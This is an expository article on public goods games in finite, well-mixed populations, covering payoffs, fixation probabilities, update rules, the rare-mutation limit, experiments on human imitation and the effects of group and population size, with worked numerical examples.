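# Public goods games in finite, well-mixed populations: how cooperation spreads and what changes its frequency

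## The public goods game and its setting

A public goods game is a model of collective effort in which each member of a group either contributes to something the whole group will share or lets the others contribute. Economists run it in laboratories with real money. Biologists apply it to organisms that don't make decisions, such as yeast. A yeast cell uses its own resources to secrete an enzyme that breaks down the sugar around it, and any cell nearby can absorb the food. Fisheries and the effort to limit climate change have a similar structure. Researchers call those who contribute cooperators and those who do not defectors.

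Evolutionary game theory is used to study which of the two behaviours becomes more common when individuals who earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators. The answer depends on the group size and the population size. The group size n is the number of players who share one pool. The population size N is the number of individuals from whom the groups form and who compete to leave offspring or attract imitators. In the running example, n is 5 and N is 100, so a player shares a pool with four others at a time but competes with all 99 others in the population.

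### Payoffs in a single group

In the linear public goods game, each cooperator puts an amount c into a common pool. The total then grows by a multiplication factor r, and all n members take equal shares of it, whether or not they paid. If k members contribute, the pool ends up holding rkc, which gives

payoff of a defector = rkc/n

payoff of a cooperator = rkc/n − c

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, describe the typical laboratory version, in which participants know beforehand that the experimenter will multiply their joint investment and divide it equally. The game is linear because every contribution adds the same amount, rc/n, to everyone's payoff. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, stress that real public goods are probably never linear, and returns that rise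 or fall with k can change the outcome. The linear game is still the usual starting point because its arithmetic is simple and its conditions are unfavorable to cooperators.

With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, each contribution adds 0.6 to every payoff in the group:

| Contributors (k) | Each defector earns | Each cooperator earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2 |
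| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 2.0 | 10 |

In every mixed group a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator, since both receive the same share but only the cooperator contributes. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains less than 1, because the switch also lowers k. Suppose that two of the four co-players contribute. The player earns 1.2 by withholding, which leaves k at 2, and 0.8 by contributing, which raises k to 3. Contributing lowers the player's payoff by 0.4 whatever the co-players do, because a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the person who made it. In general, the loss is c(1 − r/n). Experimental economists call the ratio r/n the marginal per capita return, though Hauert and McAvoy use that name for r itself.

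The same contribution also gives 0.6 to each of the other four players, so the group total rises by 2 with each contribution. If all five players contribute, each earns 2, and if all five defect, they earn nothing. Defection is nevertheless the dominant strategy, because it earns a player more whatever the others do. Universal defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

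This conflict exists only when r is between 1 and n, as *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains. If r is below 1, the pool returns less than people put in, so the group is better off without contributions. If r is above n, each contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in. With r = 6 in a group of five, for example, a contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor, so self-interest alone is enough to make everyone contribute.

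Hauert and colleagues use a common definition of a social dilemma, which Dawes published in 1980. It requires that groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, and that defectors do better than cooperators in any mixed group. Both conditions still hold at r = 6, where a defector earns 1 more than the cooperators in its group, even though it would earn still more by cooperating. Hauert and colleagues describe the dilemma in such cases as completely relaxed. The loss from contributing also depends on how the proceeds are shared. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, mention a variant in which the proceeds of a contribution go only to the other members of the group, so a contributor loses the full c however large r is.

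In the more familiar donation game, one player pays a cost to give a partner a larger benefit. Hauert and McAvoy note that one linear public goods game is equivalent to each member playing a donation game with each of the n − 1 others, at least in a population without structure. In the running example, a cooperator gives 0.6 to each of four partners at a net cost of 0.4, or 0.1 per partner. With three contributors in the group, a cooperator receives 0.6 from each of the other two and pays 0.1 for each of its four partners, which gives the payoff of 0.8 in the table. Much of what holds for pairwise cooperation therefore also holds for groups, as long as returns are linear.

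### How strategies spread

A strategy spreads when a growing share of the population uses it. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In the genetic interpretation, individuals inherit their strategy and those with higher payoffs have more offspring, as when bacterial strains compete. In the cultural interpretation, individuals look at how others are doing and tend to imitate the more successful ones. The same mathematics describes both. A large part of the approach's appeal is that neither process requires individuals to work out that defection is dominant, since it is doubtful that people are fully rational and yeast cannot reason at all.

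For an infinitely large population the standard description is the replicator equation. Let x be the fraction of cooperators, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors across all the groups they might find themselves in. Each strategy grows at a rate equal to its present share times the difference between its payoff and the population average. The average is x f_C + (1 − x) f_D, and subtracting it from f_C leaves (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), so that

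dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Cooperators increase when they earn more than defectors on average and decrease when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change fastest when half the population cooperates. It brings the change to zero when only one strategy is present, because there is then no one with a different strategy to imitate or outbreed.

If groups form at random, a player has (n − 1)x contributing co-players on average. In the running example that is 4x, and each adds 0.6 to the player's payoff, so a defector earns 2.4x and a cooperator earns 2.4x − 0.4. Selection therefore favours defectors. The equation becomes dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x), and cooperation declines from any starting frequency between 0 and 100%. A population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 50% in about 11.5 units of time and to 1% after another 11.5. The average payoff in the population is 2x, so it drops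 from 1.98 to 0.02 over the same period.

The gap in this equation is 0.4, although cooperators earn 1 less than the defectors in their own group. The gap is smaller because a cooperator's group always contains at least one contributor, the cooperator itself, which raises cooperators' average payoff across groups. When r exceeds n, this gain is larger than the contribution. Cooperators then earn more on average across the population even though they earn less than defectors in every mixed group, which Hauert and McAvoy identify as a case of Simpson's paradox (a pattern that holds within every group and reverses in the pooled data). When r is between 1 and n, the gain is smaller than the contribution, so defectors earn more on average.

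### What a well-mixed population leaves out

Random grouping assumes that everyone in the population is equally likely to meet everyone else. Game theorists call such a population well-mixed. In a population of 100, a given individual could meet 3,764,376 different sets of four co-players, all equally likely. The individual's expected payoff is the average payoff over these sets.

Few real populations are well mixed. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) note in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that animals interact more with their neighbours than with distant members of the species, and that people meet their friends more often than strangers. Such patterns can help cooperators a great deal. When offspring settle near their parents, or individuals copy their neighbours, cooperators form clusters and receive much of what other cooperators produce. Interaction among kin has a similar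 effect because relatives tend to carry the same strategy.

In the running example, a cooperator takes a net loss of 0.4 by contributing, and each additional contributing co-player raises a player's payoff by 0.6. Cooperators would therefore break even if they had, on average, two thirds of a contributor more among their four co-players than defectors have. Moderate clustering could produce this difference, but random grouping in an infinite population produces none, because both types then face the same mix of co-players.

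Repeated meetings and reputation help in another way, by letting players base their contributions on what others did before, so that a defector loses future cooperation. This is possible in well-mixed populations too. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues studied well-mixed populations in which pairs play many rounds and some players use tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The basic public goods model rules out such behaviour by also assuming that each game is a single anonymous encounter and that a player's strategy is simply to contribute or not. Under this assumption and well-mixing, cooperators start with no protection. This is unrealistic but useful, because if cooperation survives after a modeller adds an option to stay out or a fine for defectors, the addition must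 be the cause.

### Why finite populations need their own theory

The replicator equation is deterministic, but in a population of 100, chance affects who dies, who reproduces and whom an imitator observes. A lone cooperator will often disappear within a few steps, though its strategy may also spread against the odds until no defectors remain. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal point out that harmful mutants sometimes prevail in finite populations, and that even when two types have equal fitness, one eventually takes over. The central quantity is then the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy starting with one individual spreads to the whole population. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) notes that this probability depends on the population size, the payoffs and the rule by which individuals update their strategies.

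In the replicator equation, a dominated strategy such as cooperation dies out, so a theorist can safely ignore it. García and Traulsen warn that in finite populations dominated strategies can strongly affect the results when payoffs have only a weak influence on reproduction. The strength of that influence, the selection intensity β, determines how much reproduction in a finite population depends on payoff rather than chance, whereas in the replicator equation β cancels out and at most alters the speed of change.

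Finite size has a second consequence that has nothing to do with luck: a player cannot be its own partner. If 40 of the 100 individuals are cooperators, a cooperator draws its four co-players from 99 others of whom 39 cooperate, while a defector draws from 99 of whom 40 cooperate. Cooperators therefore meet slightly fewer cooperators than defectors do. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, give the resulting difference between the expected payoffs of a cooperator and a defector as

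−c[1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))]

For the running example this is −0.424, compared with −0.4 in an infinite population. The value does not depend on the number of cooperators, which simplifies later calculations.

A correction of 0.024 is nearly negligible in the linear game with small groups, but the correction is not always negligible. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare mutants cannot displace once it is common, to finite populations. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, then constructed games in which the correction matters at any finite size. In one of them, residents and mutants both earn 2 against a resident; against a mutant, a resident earns 0 and another mutant earns −1. The usual theory for infinite populations predicts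 that mutants die out. But a single mutant never meets another mutant, so it earns 2, while every resident occasionally meets the mutant and averages slightly less. Mutants keep this advantage until there are three of them, whether the population is a hundred or a million. Neill's analysis ignores chance, so the result comes only from the composition of each player's opponents.

### Notation and the running example

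The main symbols, with their values in the running example, are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Group size | 5 |
| N | Population size | 100 |
| c | Cost of contributing | 1 |
| r | Multiplication factor | 3 |
| k | Contributors in one group | 0 to 5 |
| i | Cooperators in the population | 0 to 100 |
| x | Fraction of cooperators, i/N | 0 to 1 |
| β | Selection intensity | 0.1 |
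| μ | Mutation rate: the probability of switching to a random strategy regardless of payoff | varies |
| ρ | Fixation probability | follows from the other values |

Notation varies between papers. Nguyen and colleagues use n and N as in the table, as does *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), but Hauert and colleagues use N for group size. They also use w for the ratio of the benefit added by one more cooperator to the benefit added by the previous one, whereas Traulsen and Hauert use w for selection intensity. Here w always means that ratio, and β is selection intensity.

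Under one common convention, an individual's fitness is e raised to the product of β and its payoff. With β = 0.1, a payoff advantage of 0.424 makes a defector about 4% fitter than a cooperator.

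## How a strategy spreads or dies out in a finite population

Defectors with a 4% fitness advantage can still fail to take over a population of 100. To calculate how likely each outcome is, theorists divide the process into small steps. In each step, individuals earn payoffs in randomly formed groups, and then at most one changes strategy.

### Payoffs from randomly formed groups

Take again the population with 40 cooperators, where 39 of a cooperator's 99 potential co-players cooperate. Nobody can take two places in the same group, so the draw is without replacement, which statisticians call hypergeometric sampling. In a population with i cooperators, the probability that exactly k of a cooperator's n − 1 co-players cooperate is

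(i − 1 choose k) × (N − i choose n − 1 − k) / (N − 1 choose n − 1)

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b individuals out of a. A defector faces i cooperators and N − i − 1 other defectors, so those numbers replace i − 1 and N − i. With 40 cooperators, the running example gives:

| Cooperating co-players | Probability for a cooperator | Cooperator earns | Probability for a defector | Defector earns |
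|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | −0.4 | 12.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 35.5% | 0.2 | 34.5% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 34.8% | 0.8 | 35.5% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 1.4 | 15.5% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.0 | 2.4% | 2.4 |

Weighting each payoff by its probability gives an average of 0.545 for cooperators and 0.970 for defectors, a gap of −0.424.

In the linear game there is a shortcut, because the average payoff depends only on the average number of cooperating co-players. That number is (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1) for a cooperator and (n − 1)i/(N − 1) for a defector. Each cooperating co-player adds rc/n. A cooperator also receives rc/n from its own contribution and pays c, so the average payoffs are

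f_C = (rc/n)[1 + (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1)] − c

f_D = (rc/n)(n − 1)i/(N − 1)

When we subtract f_D from f_C, the terms containing i cancel:

f_C − f_D = (rc/n)[1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1)] − c = c[r(N − n)/(n(N − 1)) − 1]

In the running example, this gap is −0.424 whatever the population's composition. Of this shortfall, 0.024 arises because a cooperator meets, on average, 4/99 (about 0.04) fewer cooperators than a defector does. The gap would be positive only if r exceeded about 5.21.

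*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also studies groups of 5 in a population of 100. It sums the payoff gap over all 99 mixed compositions of the population. With r = 3, its formula gives −42, which is 99 times −0.424.

How groups form matters little in a well-mixed population. Hauert and McAvoy consider an alternative in which every individual hosts one game and invites n − 1 random others. Each individual then plays n games on average, one as host and n − 1 as guest. Its total payoff is n times the average above, which only multiplies the selection intensity by n.

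### How one individual changes strategy

Two update rules dominate this literature. The Moran process, which comes from population genetics, describes birth and death. One individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. If fitness is exp(β × payoff), where exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and F_C and F_D are the fitness of a cooperator and a defector, then the number of cooperators rises or falls by one with probabilities

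T⁺ = [iF_C/(iF_C + (N − i)F_D)] × (N − i)/N

T⁻ = [(N − i)F_D/(iF_C + (N − i)F_D)] × i/N

In T⁺, the first factor is the probability that a cooperator reproduces and the second is the probability that its offspring replaces a defector.

The pairwise comparison process describes imitation. A randomly chosen individual looks at a randomly chosen role model and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

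1/(1 + exp[−β(role model's payoff − own payoff)])

Theorists call this the Fermi rule, after a function in statistical physics. When β is zero, the individual copies with probability one half whatever the payoffs. As β grows, it becomes ever more certain to copy a better-earning role model and to ignore a worse-earning one. At intermediate values it sometimes adopts the worse strategy. The transition probabilities are

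T⁺ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + exp[−β(f_C − f_D)])

T⁻ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + exp[β(f_C − f_D)])

With 40 cooperators, a defector looks at a cooperator with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and then copies it with probability 0.489. A cooperator looks at a defector equally often but copies it with probability 0.511. In each update, the number of cooperators therefore rises with probability 0.117, falls with probability 0.123, and stays the same with probability 0.76. Over 100 updates at roughly this composition, selection lowers the number of cooperators by about 0.5 on average, while chance typically moves it by about five in either direction, so the advantage of defectors becomes visible only over a much longer run.

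The Moran process changes the population about twice as often as the Fermi rule, with T⁺ = 0.234 and T⁻ = 0.244 at the same composition. But the ratio T⁻/T⁺ is 1.043 under both rules, because in both it equals exp[−β(f_C − f_D)]. Fixation probabilities depend only on this ratio, so the two rules give the same ones. The match is exact only with exponential fitness. Traulsen and Hauert also describe an older version of the Moran process in which fitness is 1 − β + β × payoff. That version agrees with the Fermi rule when selection is weak, but it limits how large β can be if payoffs can be negative, because fitness cannot be negative. They also mention the Wright-Fisher process, which replaces the whole population in each generation and has no exact formula for fixation probabilities.

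### The fixation probability

Let φ_i be the probability that cooperators eventually take over when there are i of them. Without mutation, a strategy that has disappeared cannot return, so φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. In between, the chance of success today equals the average chance of success after the next step:

φ_i = T⁻φ_(i−1) + (1 − T⁻ − T⁺)φ_i + T⁺φ_(i+1)

Rearranging this gives a relation between neighbouring differences, where γ_i stands for T⁻/T⁺ at composition i:

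φ_(i+1) − φ_i = γ_i(φ_i − φ_(i−1))

The difference between φ_1 and φ_0 is simply φ_1. The next difference is γ_1φ_1, the one after that γ_1γ_2φ_1, and so on. All N differences together must add up to φ_N − φ_0 = 1. The fixation probability of a single cooperator, ρ_C = φ_1, is therefore

ρ_C = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1))

If payoffs have no influence, every γ is 1 and the N terms add up to N, so ρ_C = 1/N. All N individuals are then equally likely to be the one whose strategy takes over. A strategy is advantageous if its fixation probability is above 1/N.

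In most games γ changes with the composition of the population and the sum has no simple form. In the linear public goods game the payoff gap is constant, so γ is too, and the sum is a geometric series:

ρ_C = (γ − 1)/(γ^N − 1), with γ = exp[−β(f_C − f_D)]

For the running example, γ is exp(0.0424), or about 1.043. The terms in the denominator grow from 1 to about 67 and add up to 1,582, compared with a sum of 100 under pure chance. A lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0006, or about one time in 1,600. For a lone defector, the payoff gap has the opposite sign, and the same formula gives 0.042, or about one in 24. Pure chance would give 0.01 in both cases. A lone defector usually dies out despite its permanent advantage, because it can easily lose its strategy before anyone copies it.

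For a starting group of i cooperators, we replace γ − 1 in the formula's numerator with γ^i − 1. Cooperators who start as half the population have only an 11% chance of taking over. They need to start with 84 of the 100 individuals to have an even chance.

### Long-run frequencies when mutations are rare

Without mutation, the population ends up with one strategy and stays there. The result depends on the starting point, so fixation probabilities alone do not show how common cooperation is over time. Adding occasional mutations solves this problem, because an all-defector population will sooner or later produce a cooperator, and an all-cooperator population will produce a defector. But the model then has N + 1 possible compositions with two strategies, and far more with three or four.

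When mutations are rare enough, a mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, so the population spends almost all its time with everyone using the same strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that as the mutation rate approaches zero, the long-run frequencies of strategies can be found by following only the jumps between these uniform states. The rate of a jump from "everyone uses A" to "everyone uses B" is the rate at which A-players mutate to B, multiplied by the fixation probability of a single B-player among A-players.

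Their proof assumes that without mutation every mixed population eventually becomes uniform, that two simultaneous mutations become negligibly likely compared with one, and that the small chain of jumps has a single long-run distribution. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof and extends the result to a wider class of imitation processes.

With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the calculation takes one line. In the long run the population must leave the all-cooperator state as often as it enters it, so the share of time in that state times ρ_D equals the share of time in the all-defector state times ρ_C. Hence

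share of time with full cooperation = ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D)

In the running example this is 0.00063/(0.00063 + 0.04214), or about 1.5%. If one mutant appears per 100,000 updates, cooperation always returns eventually, but an all-defector population lasts about 158 million updates on average and an all-cooperator population only about 2.4 million.

The selection intensity has a large effect on these numbers:

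| β | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over | Time with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0122 | 39.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.042 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.35 | practically 0 |

A β of 0.1 has little effect in a single comparison, but the effect accumulates over the 99 mixed compositions. The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of γ over all of them, which comes to exp(4.2), or about 67. Hauert and McAvoy therefore judge the strength of selection by the product of β and the population size. Formulas derived for weak selection can fail when this product is large, even if β is small. Wang and colleagues approximate the long-run share of cooperators as one half plus β/4 times the summed payoff gap. With the sum of −42, this gives 39.5% at β = 0.01, which is very accurate. At β = 0.1 it gives an impossible −55%, so the running example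 needs the full formula.

The ratios between mutation rates also matter, although if all the rates are equal, their common value cancels out. If defectors in the running example try cooperation ten times as often as cooperators try defection, the share of time with full cooperation rises from 1.5% to 13%, with no change in payoffs. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with a larger effect, in which there are three strategies, each the best reply to itself. With equal mutation rates, a population of 10 spends 6% of the time at the second strategy. If players of that strategy mutate a hundred times less often, this share rises to 87%. In a population of 50, it stays below 1% in both cases.

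Modellers rely on this method when they add options such as staying out of the game or punishing. As mutations become rarer, mixtures of three or more strategies become negligible even faster than mixtures of two. So a model with four strategies needs only the fixation probabilities for each pair and a four-by-four table.

### How rare mutations have to be

A mutant must take over or die out before the next mutant arrives. Hauert and McAvoy estimate that a neutral mutant needs roughly N² updates to take over, which is 10,000 in a population of 100. This gives the usual rule of thumb that the mutation rate μ must be far below 1/N², or 0.0001 for a population of that size.

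Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, replaced this rule with a mathematical bound for the Fermi process and similar rules. They measured the distance between the true long-run distribution and the approximation. In games where the two strategies do not settle into a stable mixture, the error stays small if μ is a small fraction of 1/(N ln N). For N = 100, that quantity is about 0.002. The bound describes how the permissible rate shrinks as populations grow, and a rate just under 0.002 is still much too high for the running example. The exact distribution that Wu and colleagues give for the Fermi process, in which an updating individual switches to the other strategy with probability μ, yields these values:

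| μ | Time with both strategies present | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001 | 7% | 2.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | over 99% | 31% |

The extra cooperators at high mutation rates are individuals who switched at random and whom selection has not yet removed. The approximation holds at higher mutation rates when selection is weaker. At β = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, cooperators make up 43% of the population on average, compared with 40% in the limit. Wang and colleagues used these values in some of their simulations and report that the simulations confirm their formulas.

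The approximation breaks down at much lower mutation rates if selection favours whichever strategy is rare. Cooperators and defectors then coexist, and the time until one of them disappears grows exponentially with the population size. Wu and colleagues show that, at a selection intensity of about 1, μ must then be smaller than a bound of order exp(−N)/√N. For N = 100 this is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, far below any realistic mutation rate. If β is so small that Nβ is about 1, the milder bound applies to these games too. The linear public goods game never produces such coexistence, but games with diminishing returns can. Other theorists have handled these cases by including the stable mixtures as additional states in the chain of jumps, as Pires and Broom (2022) note in *More can be better*.

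García and Traulsen concede that limits such as weak selection and rare mutation often have no direct relevance to the real world. They defend these limits because they yield general results, which then guide the study of more realistic parameters. Experiments are needed to measure how far real behaviour lies from these limits.

### Whether people copy those who earn more

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) designed an experiment to measure the update rule. They divided 400 first-semester biology students at three German universities into 25 groups of 16, and each group played 25 rounds for real money. The computer placed the 16 players on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each round, a player made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all four. When two cooperators met,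 each earned €0.30, and when two defectors met, each earned €0.10. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, which they needed to know in order to imitate successful neighbours.

The game was a pairwise prisoner's dilemma, but as in the linear public goods game, the gain from defecting was constant: a player earned €0.40 more per round by defecting, whatever the neighbours did. In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, the computer reshuffled everyone's position after each round, which brings the design closer to a well-mixed population.

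At the start, 62% of players in the groups with fixed neighbours acted as if they were copying the best earner in their neighbourhood, themselves included. The other 38% did not, and their share shrank by about 4% per round, to around 15% by the end. Probably far fewer than 62% were truly imitating, because a player who chooses at random between two options will match the best earner half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allowed for this in their simulations by treating only 24% of the initial decisions as imitation and the rest as random choice. With the share of imitation rising over time, the simulations reproduced the average level of cooperation, which began at about 70% and declined.

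The experimenters also tested the shape of the Fermi rule by comparing each player with the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. The probability of switching rose with that neighbour's lead, consistent with the rule, and the best fit gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25. If payoffs are in euros, a player one euro behind would switch with a probability of about 77%. This value can't be compared directly with the 0.1 of the running example, because β depends on the unit of payoff, but Traulsen and colleagues judged it high enough that results for weak selection may not always apply. In separate fits for cooperators and defectors, a cooperator whose payoff equalled the neighbour's switched about 53% of the time and a defector about 31%, whereas the standard Fermi rule gives both the same probability.

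The mutation rate differed most from the models. When a player and all four neighbours had made the same choice, the player had nobody different to imitate, yet cooperators still switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. The estimate for cooperators rests on only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors. Some of the cooperators' switches may also have been deliberate, since a cooperator surrounded by cooperators can expect to gain by defecting. That explanation does not work for defectors surrounded by defectors, who lose €0.40 by switching unless their example changes what others do later.

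Rates of this size are thousands of times too high for the rare-mutation limit. With μ = 0.25, the running example would have about 49% cooperators, almost all of them due to random switching. The 1.5% therefore describes the effect of selection when mutation is rare, and is a poor forecast for a group of students in their first 25 rounds.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) compares the two treatments in detail, using the same data. The team, which included several of the original experimenters, found no significant difference in how players updated, which is some reassurance that the findings do not depend on fixed neighbours. They also found a problem with the evidence for imitation. Overall, about 75% of choices matched the best earner's previous action, but defectors were almost always the best earners,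 so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. To check this, they kept each player's actions and assigned neighbours at random 10,000 times, which removes any real imitation. Choices matched the best earner's previous action only slightly more often in the real data than in the randomised data. The difference was statistically significant, though the same test on an earlier experiment had found no significant difference.

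The data can also be described without reference to payoffs. When many of their neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, while players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. It also casts doubt on the assumption that a player's strategy is a fixed action. No one in the experiment cooperated in every round, and only 11 of the 400 players always defected. What counts as a mutation in the models may often be one move in a more complicated strategy.

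*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* notes that a strategy that earns one player a high payoff may earn a low payoff for another who faces different co-players, so copying others can be a mistake. The paper therefore uses introspection dynamics, in which players revise their strategies in response to their own payoffs, without copying anyone. In a well-mixed population, everyone faces nearly the same mix of co-players over time, so a role model's average payoff is a good guide, but the result of a single round may mostly reflect which co-players the role model happened to get. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proposes experiments that vary what players can see, or record what they ask to see, to find out when people imitate and when they judge only by their own results.

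## The effect of group size and population size

In the linear game, cooperators earn more on average than defectors when the payoff gap, c[r(N − n)/(n(N − 1)) − 1], is positive. Solving for the multiplication factor gives

r > n(N − 1)/(N − n)

The threshold does not depend on the cost c. Because the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is the same at every composition of the population, the inequality also determines whether selection favors the spread of cooperation. Above the threshold, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability greater than 1/N, and with rare and symmetric mutations the population spends most of its time cooperating. Below the threshold, neither is true. Selection intensity affects the size of these differences but not the threshold. In the more general games that Hauert and McAvoy study, a strategy can meet one of these two conditions but not the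 other.

### Smaller populations need a higher multiplication factor

For groups of five, the threshold rises steeply as the population shrinks. The last two columns use r = 3 and β = 0.1, as in the running example.

| Population size (N) | Selection favours cooperation if r exceeds | Payoff gap at r = 3 | Time with full cooperation at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.21 | −0.42 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6.33 | −0.53 | 27% |
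| 10 | 9 | −0.67 | 35% |
| 5 | no value of r | −1 | 40% |

A contribution helps the contributor's competitors as well as the contributor, and in a small population it reaches a larger proportion of them. In a population of 10 with groups of 5 and r = 6, a contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor, a net gain of 0.2. Each of the nine others has a 4/9 chance of being in the same group and also receiving 1.2, so each gains 0.53 on average. Because selection acts on differences in payoff, contributing puts the contributor at a disadvantage of 0.33 relative to the rest of the population, despite the net gain.

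The last column shows that the smallest population spends the most time in full cooperation, even though its cooperators have the largest payoff disadvantage. The share of time with full cooperation is 1/(1 + exp[−β(N − 1)(f_C − f_D)]), so a given payoff gap matters less in a small population, where there are fewer mixed compositions over which its effect can accumulate. A small population therefore moves this share towards 50%, which helps cooperators only when selection is against them. At r = 6, which is above the threshold for N = 100 but below it for N = 20, the larger population spends 82% of its time in full cooperation and the smaller one 47.5%.

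When the group is the whole population, defectors earn more than cooperators however large the multiplication factor r is, because everyone receives an equal share of the pool but only cooperators contribute. Suppose all five members of a population contribute 1 and r is 6, so that each earns 5. If one switches to defection, everyone receives 4.8 from the pool, but each cooperator has contributed 1 and so earns only 3.8. The switch lowers the defector's payoff by 0.2 and each cooperator's by 1.2, which puts the defector ahead by 1. With r = 100, the defector's payoff would fall from 99 to 80 and each cooperator's to 79, leaving the same difference of 1.

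Hauert and McAvoy describe defection here as spite: an individual accepts a lower payoff in order to lower everyone else's by more. No individual has to intend this, since an imitator who compares earnings sees only that the defector has more. A milder form of the same effect occurs whenever r lies between n and the threshold. For groups of five, this range is 5 to 5.21 in a population of 100 and 5 to 9 in a population of 10.

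### Why cooperators can lose in every mixed group and still do better

Above the threshold, the population shows the Simpson's paradox mentioned earlier, which is easiest to see in pairs. With r = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5.

In a very large population where half the individuals cooperate and pairs form at random, half of the cooperators meet another cooperator and half meet a defector, so cooperators earn 1.25 on average. Defectors average 0.75, because half of them exploit a cooperator and the other half earn nothing. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators within mixed pairs, but cooperators earn 0.5 more on average across the whole population, because pairs of cooperators raise the cooperators' average and pairs of defectors lower the defectors' average.

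Such uniform groups become rare as groups grow. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator is in a uniform group about half the time in the pairwise game, but only about one time in 16 in groups of five. When the group is the entire population, it cannot be uniform as long as both strategies exist, so the paradox cannot occur.

Wardil and Amaral (2018), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, solve the same threshold for group size instead of r:

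n < Nr/(N + r − 1)

With N = 100 and r = 3, selection favours cooperation only if n is below 2.94, which means only in pairs. At β = 0.1, the population spends 99% of its time cooperating if the groups are pairs, 45% if they have three members, 6% if they have four and 1.5% if they have five.

In one model, groups shrink during play. Groups of 10 from a population of 100 play up to 10 rounds, and after each round every player stays with the same probability, whatever their strategy, so the effect on cooperation comes from group size alone. At r = 8, the critical size is about 7.5, so defectors do better in the early rounds and cooperators do better once enough players have left. If players leave too readily, the game ends before cooperators have had many rounds in a small group, while if almost nobody leaves, the group is still too large in the last round. Cooperation does best when players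 stay with a probability of about 0.77 per round. Groups can also shrink because players choose to stay out, which adds a third strategy to the game.

### What stays fixed as groups grow

Whether larger groups hinder cooperation depends on how the returns change with group size. Powers and Lehmann (2016) argue in *When is bigger better?* that the theoretical literature often obscures the effects of group size by making assumptions that conflict with empirical findings. In the linear game, three natural ways of enlarging a group each give a different result.

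As the group size n increases, a modeller can keep r fixed, so that one contribution still produces the same total, rc, but the contributor's own share of it shrinks. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the return per head, r/n, fixed, so that each contribution is worth as much to every member of a large group as to every member of a small one, and the total benefit grows with the group. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) uses a third option, the n-person prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator pays c to produce a fixed total benefit b that only the other group members share. Each of the N − 1 other individuals in the population then receives b/(N − 1) on average, whatever the group size, so the payoff gap is −c − b/(N − 1).

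The table gives the payoff gap in a population of 100 with c = 1:

| Group size | r fixed at 3 | r/n fixed at 0.6 | Benefit to others fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.48 | −0.41 | −1.03 |
| 5 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −1.03 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −0.45 | −1.03 |
| 40 | −0.95 | −0.64 | −1.03 |

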